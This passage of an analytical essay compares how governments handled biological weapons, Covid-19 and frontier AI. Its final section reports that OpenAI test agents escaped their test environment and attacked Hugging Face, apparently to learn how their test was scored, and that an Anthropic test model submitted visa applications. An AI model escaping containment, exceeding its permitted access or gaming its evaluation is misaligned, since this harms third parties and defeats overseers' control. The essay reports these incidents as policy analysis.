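If a weapons programme is worth 10 to a state and exposure would do it 50 worth of harm, the state gains by cheating as long as the chance of exposure is below one in five. For the United States in 1969, the value of a programme, *g*, was close to zero, so it had no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. It also had little to fear from a cheating rival, because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

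Soviet leaders apparently thought *g* was substantial, although they had nuclear weapons too. Two nuclear powers with similar reasons to renounce biological weapons made opposite choices, partly because they listened to different scientists. This suggests that Nixon's decision did not follow directly from American interests. Soviet leaders could also expect *p* and *c* to be low. Biopreparat ran for about fifteen years before Pasechnik described it, and the suspicions over Sverdlovsk brought no serious penalty.

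A government's signature on a treaty of this kind is weak evidence of its intentions, because honest and dishonest governments both have reason to sign. An honest government gives up weapons it can do without, in the hope that others will follow. One that plans to cheat has even more to gain, because its rivals disarm while it secretly keeps its own weapons.

A government that expects its rival to cheat may cheat in self-defence. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans had a hidden programme. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation, found them abandoned or converted to other work, and concluded that he had been wrong. If inspectors had been able to make such visits in the 1970s, the United States could have shown that it was keeping its promise.

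Biological work also makes cheating unusually easy to hide:

- Factories use the same tanks and freeze-driers to make vaccines and antibiotics as they would to make weapons.
- Most of the germs occur in nature, and laboratories need live samples to develop defences.
- A small sample can multiply into a large batch within days, so a state can keep a spare factory instead of a stockpile.
- A leak may look like a natural outbreak, as at Sverdlovsk.

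Other countries can detect nuclear tests and CFCs from abroad, but not a laboratory growing plague in a sealed tank.

### Why the protocol failed in 2001

After Yeltsin's admission, members tried to add the missing checks. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol to the treaty. Countries that joined it would have to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would visit some of these sites and investigate suspected violations.

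In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it would not catch or deter a determined cheat, but would put American defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. The drug industry had lobbied against intrusive visits. That September, The New York Times reported that the government also had secret projects that would have been hard to explain to foreign inspectors. In one, the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. Officials considered the project defensive and therefore legal.

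Mahley had a point, since inspectors visiting a declared vaccine factory would learn nothing about an undeclared one. But inspections can be useful without catching every cheat. In the example above, they need only raise the chance of exposure past one in five, and even a modest system might deter a government unsure whether cheating is worthwhile. It is harder to say whether that benefit justified the loss of secrecy, because nobody knew how much the visits would raise the chance of exposure. The United States was not the only obstacle. Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological equipment, which Western governments refused.

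That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick had done it. The attacks led the United States to spend far more on defence against biological weapons, but it did not change its mind about the protocol. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

### A small office and another round of talks

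The treaty got a permanent secretariat only in 2006, and for most of its existence that office has had three or four permanent staff. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has several hundred. Toby Ord noted in 2020 that the convention's budget, about $1.4 million a year, was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. According to estimates from the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, the first steps to strengthen the treaty would cost two to three times the current budget. Many governments, however, try to keep spending on international bodies flat. In February 2026 delegates agreed to expand the office's role but left the number of new staff blank, the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2026) reported.

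In 2022 members set up a working group to consider verification and other improvements, the first serious attempt since 2001. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. In December 2025 it ran out of time after agreeing on about half of its draft report. The members' annual meeting the following week lasted one day instead of three because Russia blocked the agenda.

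Meanwhile, on 23 September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the arms control blog The Trench, describes how little detail came with the offer. Trump spent less than two minutes on it in a speech of nearly an hour, and the White House published no plan. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again only in his last paragraph, without linking it to AI.

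Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to worry less about the details and use the political opening. This was reasonable advice, since American opposition had been a large obstacle for more than twenty years. But when the working group met in August 2026, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. AI can help with verification by searching declarations, research papers and trade records for anything odd, but countries began exchanging annual declarations only in the 1980s, many do not submit them, and a government with a secret laboratory would leave it out. Software could help inspectors choose where to look, but they would still need permission to go there.

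By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and disputes remained over export controls, money and the role of consensus. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who had chaired the conference that set up the group, warned that without an agreement the whole process might implode. The group's last session was due on 7–11 December 2026, before a full review of the treaty in 2027.

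Even a successful session would not bring inspections, because the draft would only set up another working group to develop verification measures, possibly including binding ones. The technology will keep advancing while that group works. The chairman opened the August session by citing recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled threats and attacks on agriculture.

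Governments are also arguing over how to investigate an attack. The UN secretary-general can send experts to examine alleged uses of biological weapons, under rules the General Assembly approved in 1990. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and fifteen other countries asked for a review of those rules, according to a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). A review could update the rules or make it harder to send experts.

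### How well governments handled the danger

The general danger of biological weapons was visible early. Governments banned the use of germs in war in 1925, and by the 1960s American tests had shown what the weapons might do. Most leaders believed the weapons were dangerous, and Soviet leaders wanted them partly for that reason. Other governments could not see the Soviet programme clearly until an insider defected, years after it began.

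Self-interest led the United States to give up its biological weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building them. Soviet leaders could hope to vaccinate their own troops and choose when to use the weapons, so fear of an epidemic did not deter them. A treaty was possible despite the rivalry between the two countries because the American government thought it had little to lose even if the Soviet Union cheated. But the rivalry gave the Soviet Union a motive to cheat, and later made governments unwilling to show each other their laboratories.

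The ban did not stop the most dangerous programme, the Soviet Union's, which grew after the ban and shrank because of defectors and the country's collapse. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny. Still, few countries have built biological weapons on a large scale. The BioWeapons Prevention Project gives the convention much of the credit, and the ban has probably made the weapons more shameful to own. Their limited military value must also have helped, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

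Dedicated effort mattered in 1969, though the programme was an easy target. Officials carried out the review, but Laird asked for it partly because he expected criticism, and journalists and scientists had made the programme an embarrassment. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), which gives the president most of the credit, acknowledges that activists had been pushing for exactly what he did. Without them, a later president might have ended the programme anyway to save money. In the Soviet Union, Ovchinnikov used similar access to leaders to argue for more weapons, and hardly anyone was free to campaign against him.

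## Covid-19: a predicted disaster, late decisions and a fast vaccine

Soviet leaders saw some use in biological weapons, but hardly any government gains from a natural pandemic, so Covid-19 is a fairly clean test of the argument for hope. Officials had expected a pandemic for years, and this one endangered presidents and prime ministers along with everybody else. The disease appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. Countries have reported about seven million deaths, but the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic directly or indirectly caused roughly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

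### A danger at the top of the list

The British government publishes a register of possible national emergencies, which from its first edition in 2008 ranked pandemic influenza highest for likely impact. In 2016 officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that Britain could not cope with a severe one. They worried much less about new diseases, and the 2017 register suggested that one might infect several thousand people and kill up to 100.

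Britain still looked well prepared compared with other countries. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. Both later had higher Covid-19 death rates than most other rich countries.

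Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found that scores of this kind explained very little of the difference in infections or deaths. Countries where people trusted the government and each other tended to have fewer infections. A year later, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found partial support for the index. Poor countries had looked successful because they had few old people and left many deaths unrecorded. After the team adjusted for both, countries with higher scores did somewhat better, though the United States was still a clear exception. The index mostly measured resources such as laboratories and written plans, and a country can have both but lack a leader who uses them in time.

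Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, found in her first report that the country was "ill prepared", although people had assumed it was among the best prepared in the world (VaccineNation, *UK COVID-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change*). She said Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" by concentrating on influenza (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). George Osborne, a former chancellor, told her that nobody had thought lockdowns possible until China imposed one, and that the Treasury therefore had no reason to plan for them. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse described lockdown as "contrived in real time" (UnHerd). Hallett also blamed groupthink and the constant turnover of ministers and officials, who took the lessons of earlier emergencies with them when they left (Civil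 Service World).

The warning was therefore right in general but wrong about the details. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett said that experts believe there will be another pandemic.

### Spring 2020: few advisers pressed for speed

Britain had several weeks' notice. Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* (November 2025) says that the warning signs were there once scientists knew that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread abroad. The government should have sped up its response then, the report says, but "February 2020 was a lost month". Ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80 per cent of the population, but the health department had wrongly assured them that the country was ready.

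Ministers had little urgent advice to act on at this stage. Efforts to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but the experts did not recommend a change because they didn't know how far it had spread. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the WHO. The students in Latané and Darley's smoke experiment also looked to see what others were doing. BBC News reported that senior advisers later admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, said they had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

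Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, was more worried. He sat on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main panel of experts. On 10 March he bypassed it and emailed an aide in Downing Street a paper on when to impose restrictions. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he would not have done so if he had been satisfied that SAGE's communications with the government properly reflected his views.

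By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than anyone had thought and that hospitals might be overwhelmed. Three days later the government asked people to avoid social contact and to isolate if they or their families fell ill. On 23 March it ordered everyone to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* defends that order but argues that it should have come a week earlier, and that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days that month, so a week's delay meant roughly three to five times as many.

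### What the lost week cost

Hallett estimates that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48 per cent of deaths in the first wave. The estimate rests on a model that Edward Knock, Ferguson and colleagues published in 2021. To estimate how fast the virus had been spreading at each stage, they adjusted a simulation of the epidemic until it matched the records of hospital admissions, deaths and test results. They then reran it with restrictions a week earlier.

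In the second run, deaths fell from about 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 per cent range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower figure. Even if the model's assumptions are right, the delay could therefore have caused between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK* criticised Hallett's summary for claiming that modelling had "established" the figure. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator, when asked, that the simulation brought forward both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown, whereas the summary attributed the whole effect to an earlier lockdown. Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" had been "too definitive". He stood by the conclusion, saying it rested on all the evidence, and pointed out that the original paper had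 not made its assumption clear.

Other critics doubt the finding itself. The medical researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). A commentator for UnHerd (2025) complained that Hallett had ignored research on whether lockdowns save lives, and cited a review which found that they cut Covid deaths by only about 3 per cent. Other researchers have disputed how that review chose its studies. The review also compared lockdowns with voluntary measures, so it gives little evidence on whether the same restrictions would have worked better a week sooner.

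It is even harder to say how many of these people would have survived the whole pandemic. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry does not claim an earlier lockdown would have lowered Britain's total of 227,000 deaths. Someone who avoided infection in April could still catch the virus and die in January, although each month's delay brought a vaccine closer. One witness to the Inquiry, who thinks Britain could have avoided lockdowns altogether, wrote for allAfrica that most witnesses wanted the March lockdown a week earlier and that Matt Hancock, then health secretary, wanted it three weeks earlier.

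### September 2020: the prime minister refuses a short lockdown

By the autumn, ministers had far better information and clearer advice. According to *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), infections might have been doubling every seven days when SAGE met on 21 September. SAGE listed possible measures, including a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down. The scientists warned that without urgent action the country faced a "very large epidemic with catastrophic consequences", The Week's *Revealed* reported three weeks later, when the government released the papers.

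Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told people to work from home if they could and made pubs close at ten. He had already limited gatherings to six people, which SAGE had warned was unlikely to be enough. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a local blog's copy of the Inquiry's findings, describes him repeatedly changing his mind through September and October while still rejecting a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. He then ordered a four-week lockdown from 5 November. Hallett thinks a circuit breaker in September might have made it unnecessary, and she calls repeating the spring's mistakes "inexcusable".

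Johnson had some expert support for his choice. On 20 September he had consulted several outside scientists, including Heneghan, who argued against another national lockdown. The Treasury was worried about jobs. In August it had paid for part of people's restaurant meals to help the industry, without telling Vallance in advance, according to BBC News. Like Truman in 1950, Johnson could find advisers who agreed with him, though most of those officially responsible for the science opposed his choice.

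Scotland's government responded to outbreaks quickly with strict local rules and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. Ministers in Northern Ireland imposed four weeks of restrictions instead of the six their advisers wanted. These governments had much the same scientific evidence, so the advice alone does not explain their different decisions.

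### Brazil and Taiwan

Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, rejected scientific advice more openly. He called Covid a "little flu" and campaigned against state governors' restrictions. On 16 April 2020 he dismissed his health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, a doctor who supported social distancing. Nelson Teich, the cancer specialist who replaced him, resigned on 15 May after Bolsonaro pressed for wider use of chloroquine, a malaria drug with no proven benefit against Covid. An army general took over the ministry. Governors and mayors could still impose their own restrictions, which limited the damage, but Brazil has reported about 700,000 deaths, more than any country except the United States.

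Taiwan's government acted before it knew what the disease was. On 31 December 2019, the day the WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from the city. They soon quarantined travellers and rationed masks. In 2020 Taiwan recorded seven Covid deaths among more than 23 million people and never ordered a general lockdown.

Taiwan's officials had learned from SARS, a related virus that killed dozens of people there in 2003. The government rebuilt its system for controlling epidemics afterwards, and the vice-president in 2020, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had run the health ministry during the outbreak. Taiwan also had the advantage of being an island. Most of its Covid deaths came in 2022, when the more contagious Omicron variant got past its controls, but by then people had been able to get vaccinated.

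### Operation Warp Speed

The American government handled the outbreak badly but vaccine development extremely well. On 15 May 2020 President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the health and defence departments. A company normally develops a vaccine one step at a time, because it doesn't want to build a factory for a product that may fail. The government took on that risk by paying for large trials, manufacturing and hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The trials were as large as usual, but other work continued alongside them.

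The programme supported six main candidates, two from each of three technologies. Suppose that each had a 30 per cent chance of success and that their chances were independent. The probability that at least one would work is then

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

Two vaccines of the same type could fail for the same reason, so the real odds of success were probably lower than if each vaccine's result were independent. This shared risk was a good reason to use three technologies.

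By the end of 2020 the American government had committed about $18 billion to its vaccine programme. At the Transportation Department's value of $11.8 million per life saved, the programme would have been worth its cost if it saved about 1,500 Americans. American regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken about four years. One group of researchers estimates that Covid vaccines had saved 2.5 million lives worldwide by late 2024, while another estimates that they saved more than 14 million in the first year alone.

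Warp Speed doesn't deserve all the credit. Pfizer refused government money for development, though it accepted an advance order worth $1.95 billion. Britain authorised the same vaccine first and started using it on 8 December. American officials were also slower to deliver doses than to buy them. They aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year and reached fewer than three million.

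The speed also depended on work that began long before the pandemic. Government scientists had spent years studying how to make vaccines against related coronaviruses. In 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, governments and charitable foundations set up CEPI, a fund for epidemic vaccines. CEPI began paying for work on a Covid vaccine in January 2020.

The vaccine also suited Trump politically. Although he played down the virus in public, he disliked restrictions, and a vaccine offered a way to end them. He hoped to have one before the November election.

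### Why preparation wins few votes

Politicians get less credit for spending money before a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how American voters responded to federal spending on storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. They combined records of spending and damage with the results of the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. In simplified form, their main equation was

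*vote* = *a* × *damage* + *b* × *relief* + *c* × *preparedness* + *d* × *previous vote* + other terms

Here *vote* is the share of a county's vote won by the president's party. *Relief* is spending after disasters, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and *preparedness* is spending before them, such as on flood defences. The other terms account for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election, so the equation tests whether the president's party gained votes where spending had risen more than elsewhere.

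Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

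Healy and Malhotra then estimated what preparedness was worth. When spending on it over two election cycles rose by 1 per cent, damage in the next cycle fell by 0.105 per cent:

1. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, which here means the three years before an election, so a 1 per cent rise in preparedness prevented about $49.4 million of it.
2. That rise cost about $6.7 million.
3. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle.
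4. Flood defences and similar projects last for years. With 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year, the total benefit came to about $15.

These are average returns, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next project would probably return less if the government had already paid for the most urgent ones. They also counted only damage to property and crops, and pandemics may not follow the same pattern.

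The evidence is mixed on whether voters are short-sighted, as the title suggests. They didn't respond more strongly to spending in the year before an election, as they should have if they simply forgot earlier spending. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no detectable reward for equally recent shared relief such as clearing debris.

The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty have proposed an explanation that does not assume voters are foolish. Voters often cannot tell whether a politician is spending on prevention because the danger is real or because the money will benefit friends and supporters. After a disaster, they can see that people need help. An honest politician may therefore avoid worthwhile prevention because it would look suspicious. This could also explain why direct payments win votes, since people know that the money arrived. If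 Gailmard and Patty are right, independent experts who confirm that a measure is needed could do more to make prevention popular than greater concern about the future would.

Voters may also care more about disaster preparedness than politicians think. Legislators usually assume that voters care more about relief, but the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found more support for preparedness than earlier research had suggested. Experience of disasters doesn't seem to increase that support much. In one survey, Americans with medium or high exposure to disasters were no more willing to pay for preparation than those with little exposure.

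### The money after the pandemic

Covid was a far larger warning than SARS had been for Taiwan, but it has not led to a lasting rise in American spending on preparedness. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion programme to prepare for the next pandemic, and Congress funded little of it. In 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by the middle of 2025 it had almost no staff. That August the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type Pfizer and Moderna made for Covid. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

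International efforts have gone somewhat better. In 2022 governments set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare, but it has raised much less than the roughly $10 billion a year that experts thought those countries needed from abroad. In May 2025 WHO members, without the United States, adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left its hardest question, how to share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them, to a separate annex.

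In January 2025 the UK government replied to Hallett's first report, saying that preparations had improved since 2020 but "we have to go further". It ran a large pandemic exercise that autumn and replied to her second report in March 2026. The exercise and replies show that officials remember the danger, but officials also knew from Cygnus, before Covid-19, that the country was unprepared.

### How far a pandemic resembles a danger from AI

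Officials knew about the danger of a pandemic years ahead, and the outbreak was visible in January 2020. Britain, however, tested too few people to see how far the virus had spread. Most leaders believed that pandemics happen but were slow to believe that this one required drastic action. They could be slow in the same way with AI if they are preparing for one kind of failure and an unfamiliar kind occurs. Delay would also be harmful if AI systems improved or spread as fast as infections did.

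Self-interest was a weaker motive than we would expect from the argument for hope. Johnson spent three nights in intensive care with Covid in April 2020 and still refused the circuit-breaker lockdown in September. Bolsonaro caught the disease in July and did not change his policy. But Covid killed only a small share of the people it infected, so a leader could reasonably expect to survive it. An AI catastrophe that threatened everyone would give leaders a stronger reason to act, if they believed in it. With both Covid and AI, restrictions impose an immediate burden, and the people they save may never know they were saved.

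Rivalry did little to stop governments from controlling infections at home, because locking down did not leave a country vulnerable to rivals that stayed open. Chinese officials did suppress early warnings, and governments competed for masks and vaccine doses. Competition may even have sped up vaccine development, whereas states competing to build AI would be racing to create the source of the danger.

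The response came too late in most countries to prevent enormous loss of life, but it was far larger than almost anyone had predicted. Governments closed schools, paid workers to stay at home and bought vaccines before they existed. This fits Schubert's view that people underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster. Governments could still respond late because even the worst mistakes left most people alive, and they could see from daily counts of cases and deaths whether a policy was working. Britain had a second chance in the autumn of 2020 and repeated many of its earlier mistakes. People might not get a second chance after losing control of a powerful AI.

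Warp Speed is an encouraging precedent for spending on safety research, but its goal was clear and testable. A trial with tens of thousands of volunteers could show within months whether a vaccine worked. Researchers have no comparable test to show that a highly capable AI will remain under human control, so governments could not fund six candidate solutions and rely on a trial to show which ones work.

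Once hospitals began to fill, governments responded without needing a campaign, and most would probably have imposed restrictions without Ferguson's email. Dedicated effort mattered more before the outbreak, when CEPI's founders raised money for vaccines against diseases that might never spread and scientists studied coronaviruses, though few voters had heard of them. Governments paid for much of that work, but they have since cut some of it, and the next pandemic could start before they restore it.

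## The United States government and frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Most companies that build frontier AI models are American, which gives the United States more power over the danger of an AI catastrophe than any other country. It has relied mainly on voluntary commitments by companies, which no law enforces. Most governments imposed lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic once hospitals began to fill. AI has not yet done visible harm on anything like that scale, so American policy so far mostly shows how a government treats a danger that is still only predicted.

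### Promises, a reporting duty, and promises again

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. They also promised to let outside experts take part in the testing and to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises were not legally binding.

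Biden went further on 30 October with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind a company only where Congress has given the president that power. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, more than any known model had needed at the time, had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, its security and the results of its safety tests. A company could still release a model that had done badly on those tests. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and this reporting duty was the main part that bound AI developers.

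Biden apparently took the danger seriously. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president plenty more to worry about. Biden's Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule on reporting, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

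Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president, ending a reporting duty that had lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later he told agencies to look for any actions they had taken under the order that might obstruct his own policy, and to "suspend, revise, or rescind" them, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

The testing institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026) was largely about removing regulations and building data centres. But it also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that the government support research on controlling AI systems. It put no duties on developers. A further order that December targeted state AI laws. Lathrop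 GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* (2026) describes that order as the background to what followed.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, made some officials more worried about cyber-attacks. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, played a large part in shaping the government's response. The Commerce Department had already signed new agreements with frontier developers to test models through CAISI, and the White House drafted an executive order to build on them.

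The draft placed very few demands on the companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes most of it as instructions for the government to defend its own computers. A developer could volunteer a model for inspection for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners. The National Security Agency would set a classified test to decide which models were capable enough to qualify. The draft stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

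Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May in front of the companies' leaders. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump had spoken since the previous evening with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". An unnamed source gave Axios another reason, that Trump "just hates regulation".

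*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was to the inspection period. Some people in the industry had wanted to cut it from 90 days to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed version allows up to 30. The callers therefore delayed the order by twelve days and probably helped to shorten the inspection period, but they did not stop the order from being signed.

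*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, kept the sentence ruling out compulsory approval. Yet that same month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and later let Mythos return in a limited form with more safeguards, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). The law firm Jones Walker noted that on 30 April the administration had also blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. So the government interfered with frontier models when it was worried enough, but it decided case by case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called this approach "opaque and essentially lawless".

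### A warning shot in July

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

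The Hugging Face attack was a warning, and it exposed a gap in the June order. The order dealt with what developers who volunteered should do before releasing a model, but the attack happened during testing. Officials were still within the 60 days they had been given to design the voluntary scheme.

The companies reacted before the government did. Later in July, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in ability, Scribner reported. Each company also paused some of its own work and resumed it after adding safeguards. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed.

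Some of the companies' own researchers were much blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Senator Bernie Sanders asked his colleagues to meet to discuss the danger, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating the leading developers, but Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

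Axios reported that by 14 September Trump had rejected calls for guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In December the Czech newspaper iDNES.cz wrote in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that he still did not share the fear that AI could destroy humanity and insisted that nobody could put a brake on its development.

He did, however, want something from the companies. On 29 September he and the leaders of six of them signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new official name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined Biden's commitments in 2023, were not among them. Each signatory should have:

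- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and see that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord covers training as well as release, so on paper it would, unlike the June order, apply to an incident like July's. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. It does say that laws might eventually be sensible.

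On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its first stated purpose was to keep America ahead, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, first reported that the force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days to advise on the government's role.

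By then the force had an incident to deal with, because a test model of Anthropic's had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on cyber-attacks, biological risks and control of models. One of the leaders, Emil Michael of the defence department, took on building a system for companies to report incidents. The first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

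On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories, and the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, CNA (2026) reported. Each company also "will aim" to have a board committee review by 31 January whether it is keeping to the accord.

| Date | Days since the attack began | Step | Whom it binds |
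|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | 5 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Nobody |
| 18 August | 38 | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | Nobody |
| 29 September | 80 | Trump and six companies sign the accord | Nobody in law |
| 4 October | 85 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Officials |
| 15 October | 96 | The force adopts its charter | Officials |
| 3 December | 145 | Officials and companies set dates | Nobody in law |
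| 31 December | 173 | Internal teams and auditors due | Nobody in law |
| 31 January 2027 | 204 | Minimum standards and board reviews due | Nobody in law |
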